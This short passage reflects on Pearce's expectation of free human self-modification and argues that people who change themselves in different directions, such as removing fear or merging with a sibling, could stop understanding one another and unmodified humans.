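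The future could be incomprehensible even to people who had changed themselves, unless they had all changed in the same way. Pearce expects people to edit themselves as they please, and a person who had removed fear might find someone who had merged with a sibling just as puzzling as we would. People who modified themselves in different directions could stop understanding one another, as well as us. They could, however, try on each other's changes, whereas an unmodified person would have to ask for an explanation from someone who could still speak.
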